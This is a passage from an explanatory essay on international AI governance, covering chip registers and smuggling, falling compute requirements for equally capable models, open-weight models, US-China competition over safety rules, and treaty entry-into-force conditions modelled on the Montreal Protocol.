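Sampling works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into the country in 2024. With an estimate that uncertain, enough chips for several training runs of 29,000 chips each could go unnoticed. At first, the export controls also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. An international register would need to record who uses chips as well as who owns them.

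Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for a treaty, as they are for Aguirre's limits on computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Later estimates of this rate have been higher. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model in 100 days, if the original took 10²⁶ operations and chips don't improve.

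| Years later | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

Within four years, a job that now needs a giant data centre might fit in a single room. If the computing required fell threefold each year and the price of computing also fell by 30% a year, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $70,000 five years later. A fixed computing limit would therefore stop covering dangerous models, while a falling limit would gradually bring universities and small companies under inspection. Laws that use computing to decide which developers to regulate, as the EU's and California's do, have the same weakness, so they also need tests of what a model can do.

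Computing power remains a better point of control for large-scale use of AI. A group that secretly trained a capable model could run a few copies on a few chips, but running a million agents at once would still take a large data centre.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to control because no order can recall the copies. Export controls therefore have to act at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues. By late 2026, the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading closed ones, so blocking a closed model because it is good at hacking may delay the danger by less than a year. The delay still helps if people use it to repair software, and the June order set up a clearing house to coordinate these repairs.

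### Would restraint hand China the lead?

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. This is the two-developer game with a penalty on only one developer. The narrow gap strengthens the argument, since a leader only a few months ahead can't pause for long without risking its lead. The June directive also gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. A business in Brazil that lost access to Fable without warning might well prefer a Chinese model that it can run on its own machines and that Washington can't switch off.

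How much a rule shrinks a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day review before release delays each model by a month, but research continues during the review, so the lead in products falls to five months and stays there. A rule that stopped research for a month with each new generation would eliminate the lead after six generations. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to short reviews but a strong one to a long pause that binds only one country.

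China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, and regulators had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024. The reviews mostly concern political content, so they are not evidence that China's government worries about losing control of AI. But Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while complying with them, which suggests that an industry can keep advancing when its products are reviewed before release.

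A shortage of chips has probably held Chinese developers back more than regulation has held back American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The United States could therefore make its own developers more careful and still keep much of its lead through chip controls. But this approach may increase hostility, which makes both sides cut safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

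A faster leader may also speed up its followers. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities by distillation. If followers learn partly from the leader's products, releasing a stronger model sooner helps them too. A government worried about China would then gain more from protecting its developers' models against copying than from exempting those developers from safety rules.

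Holding back the most dangerous systems for years would still require an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither country wanted to hand such decisions to AI, and it included no inspections.

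A treaty can protect its first members from being bound while their rivals are not by taking effect only once enough rivals have joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals required ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests set a much stricter condition, ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and 30 years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty could base its condition on computing power instead of the number of countries, taking effect once the states with most of the world's advanced chips had joined. The United States and China would each still have a veto in practice, but the other members would not.
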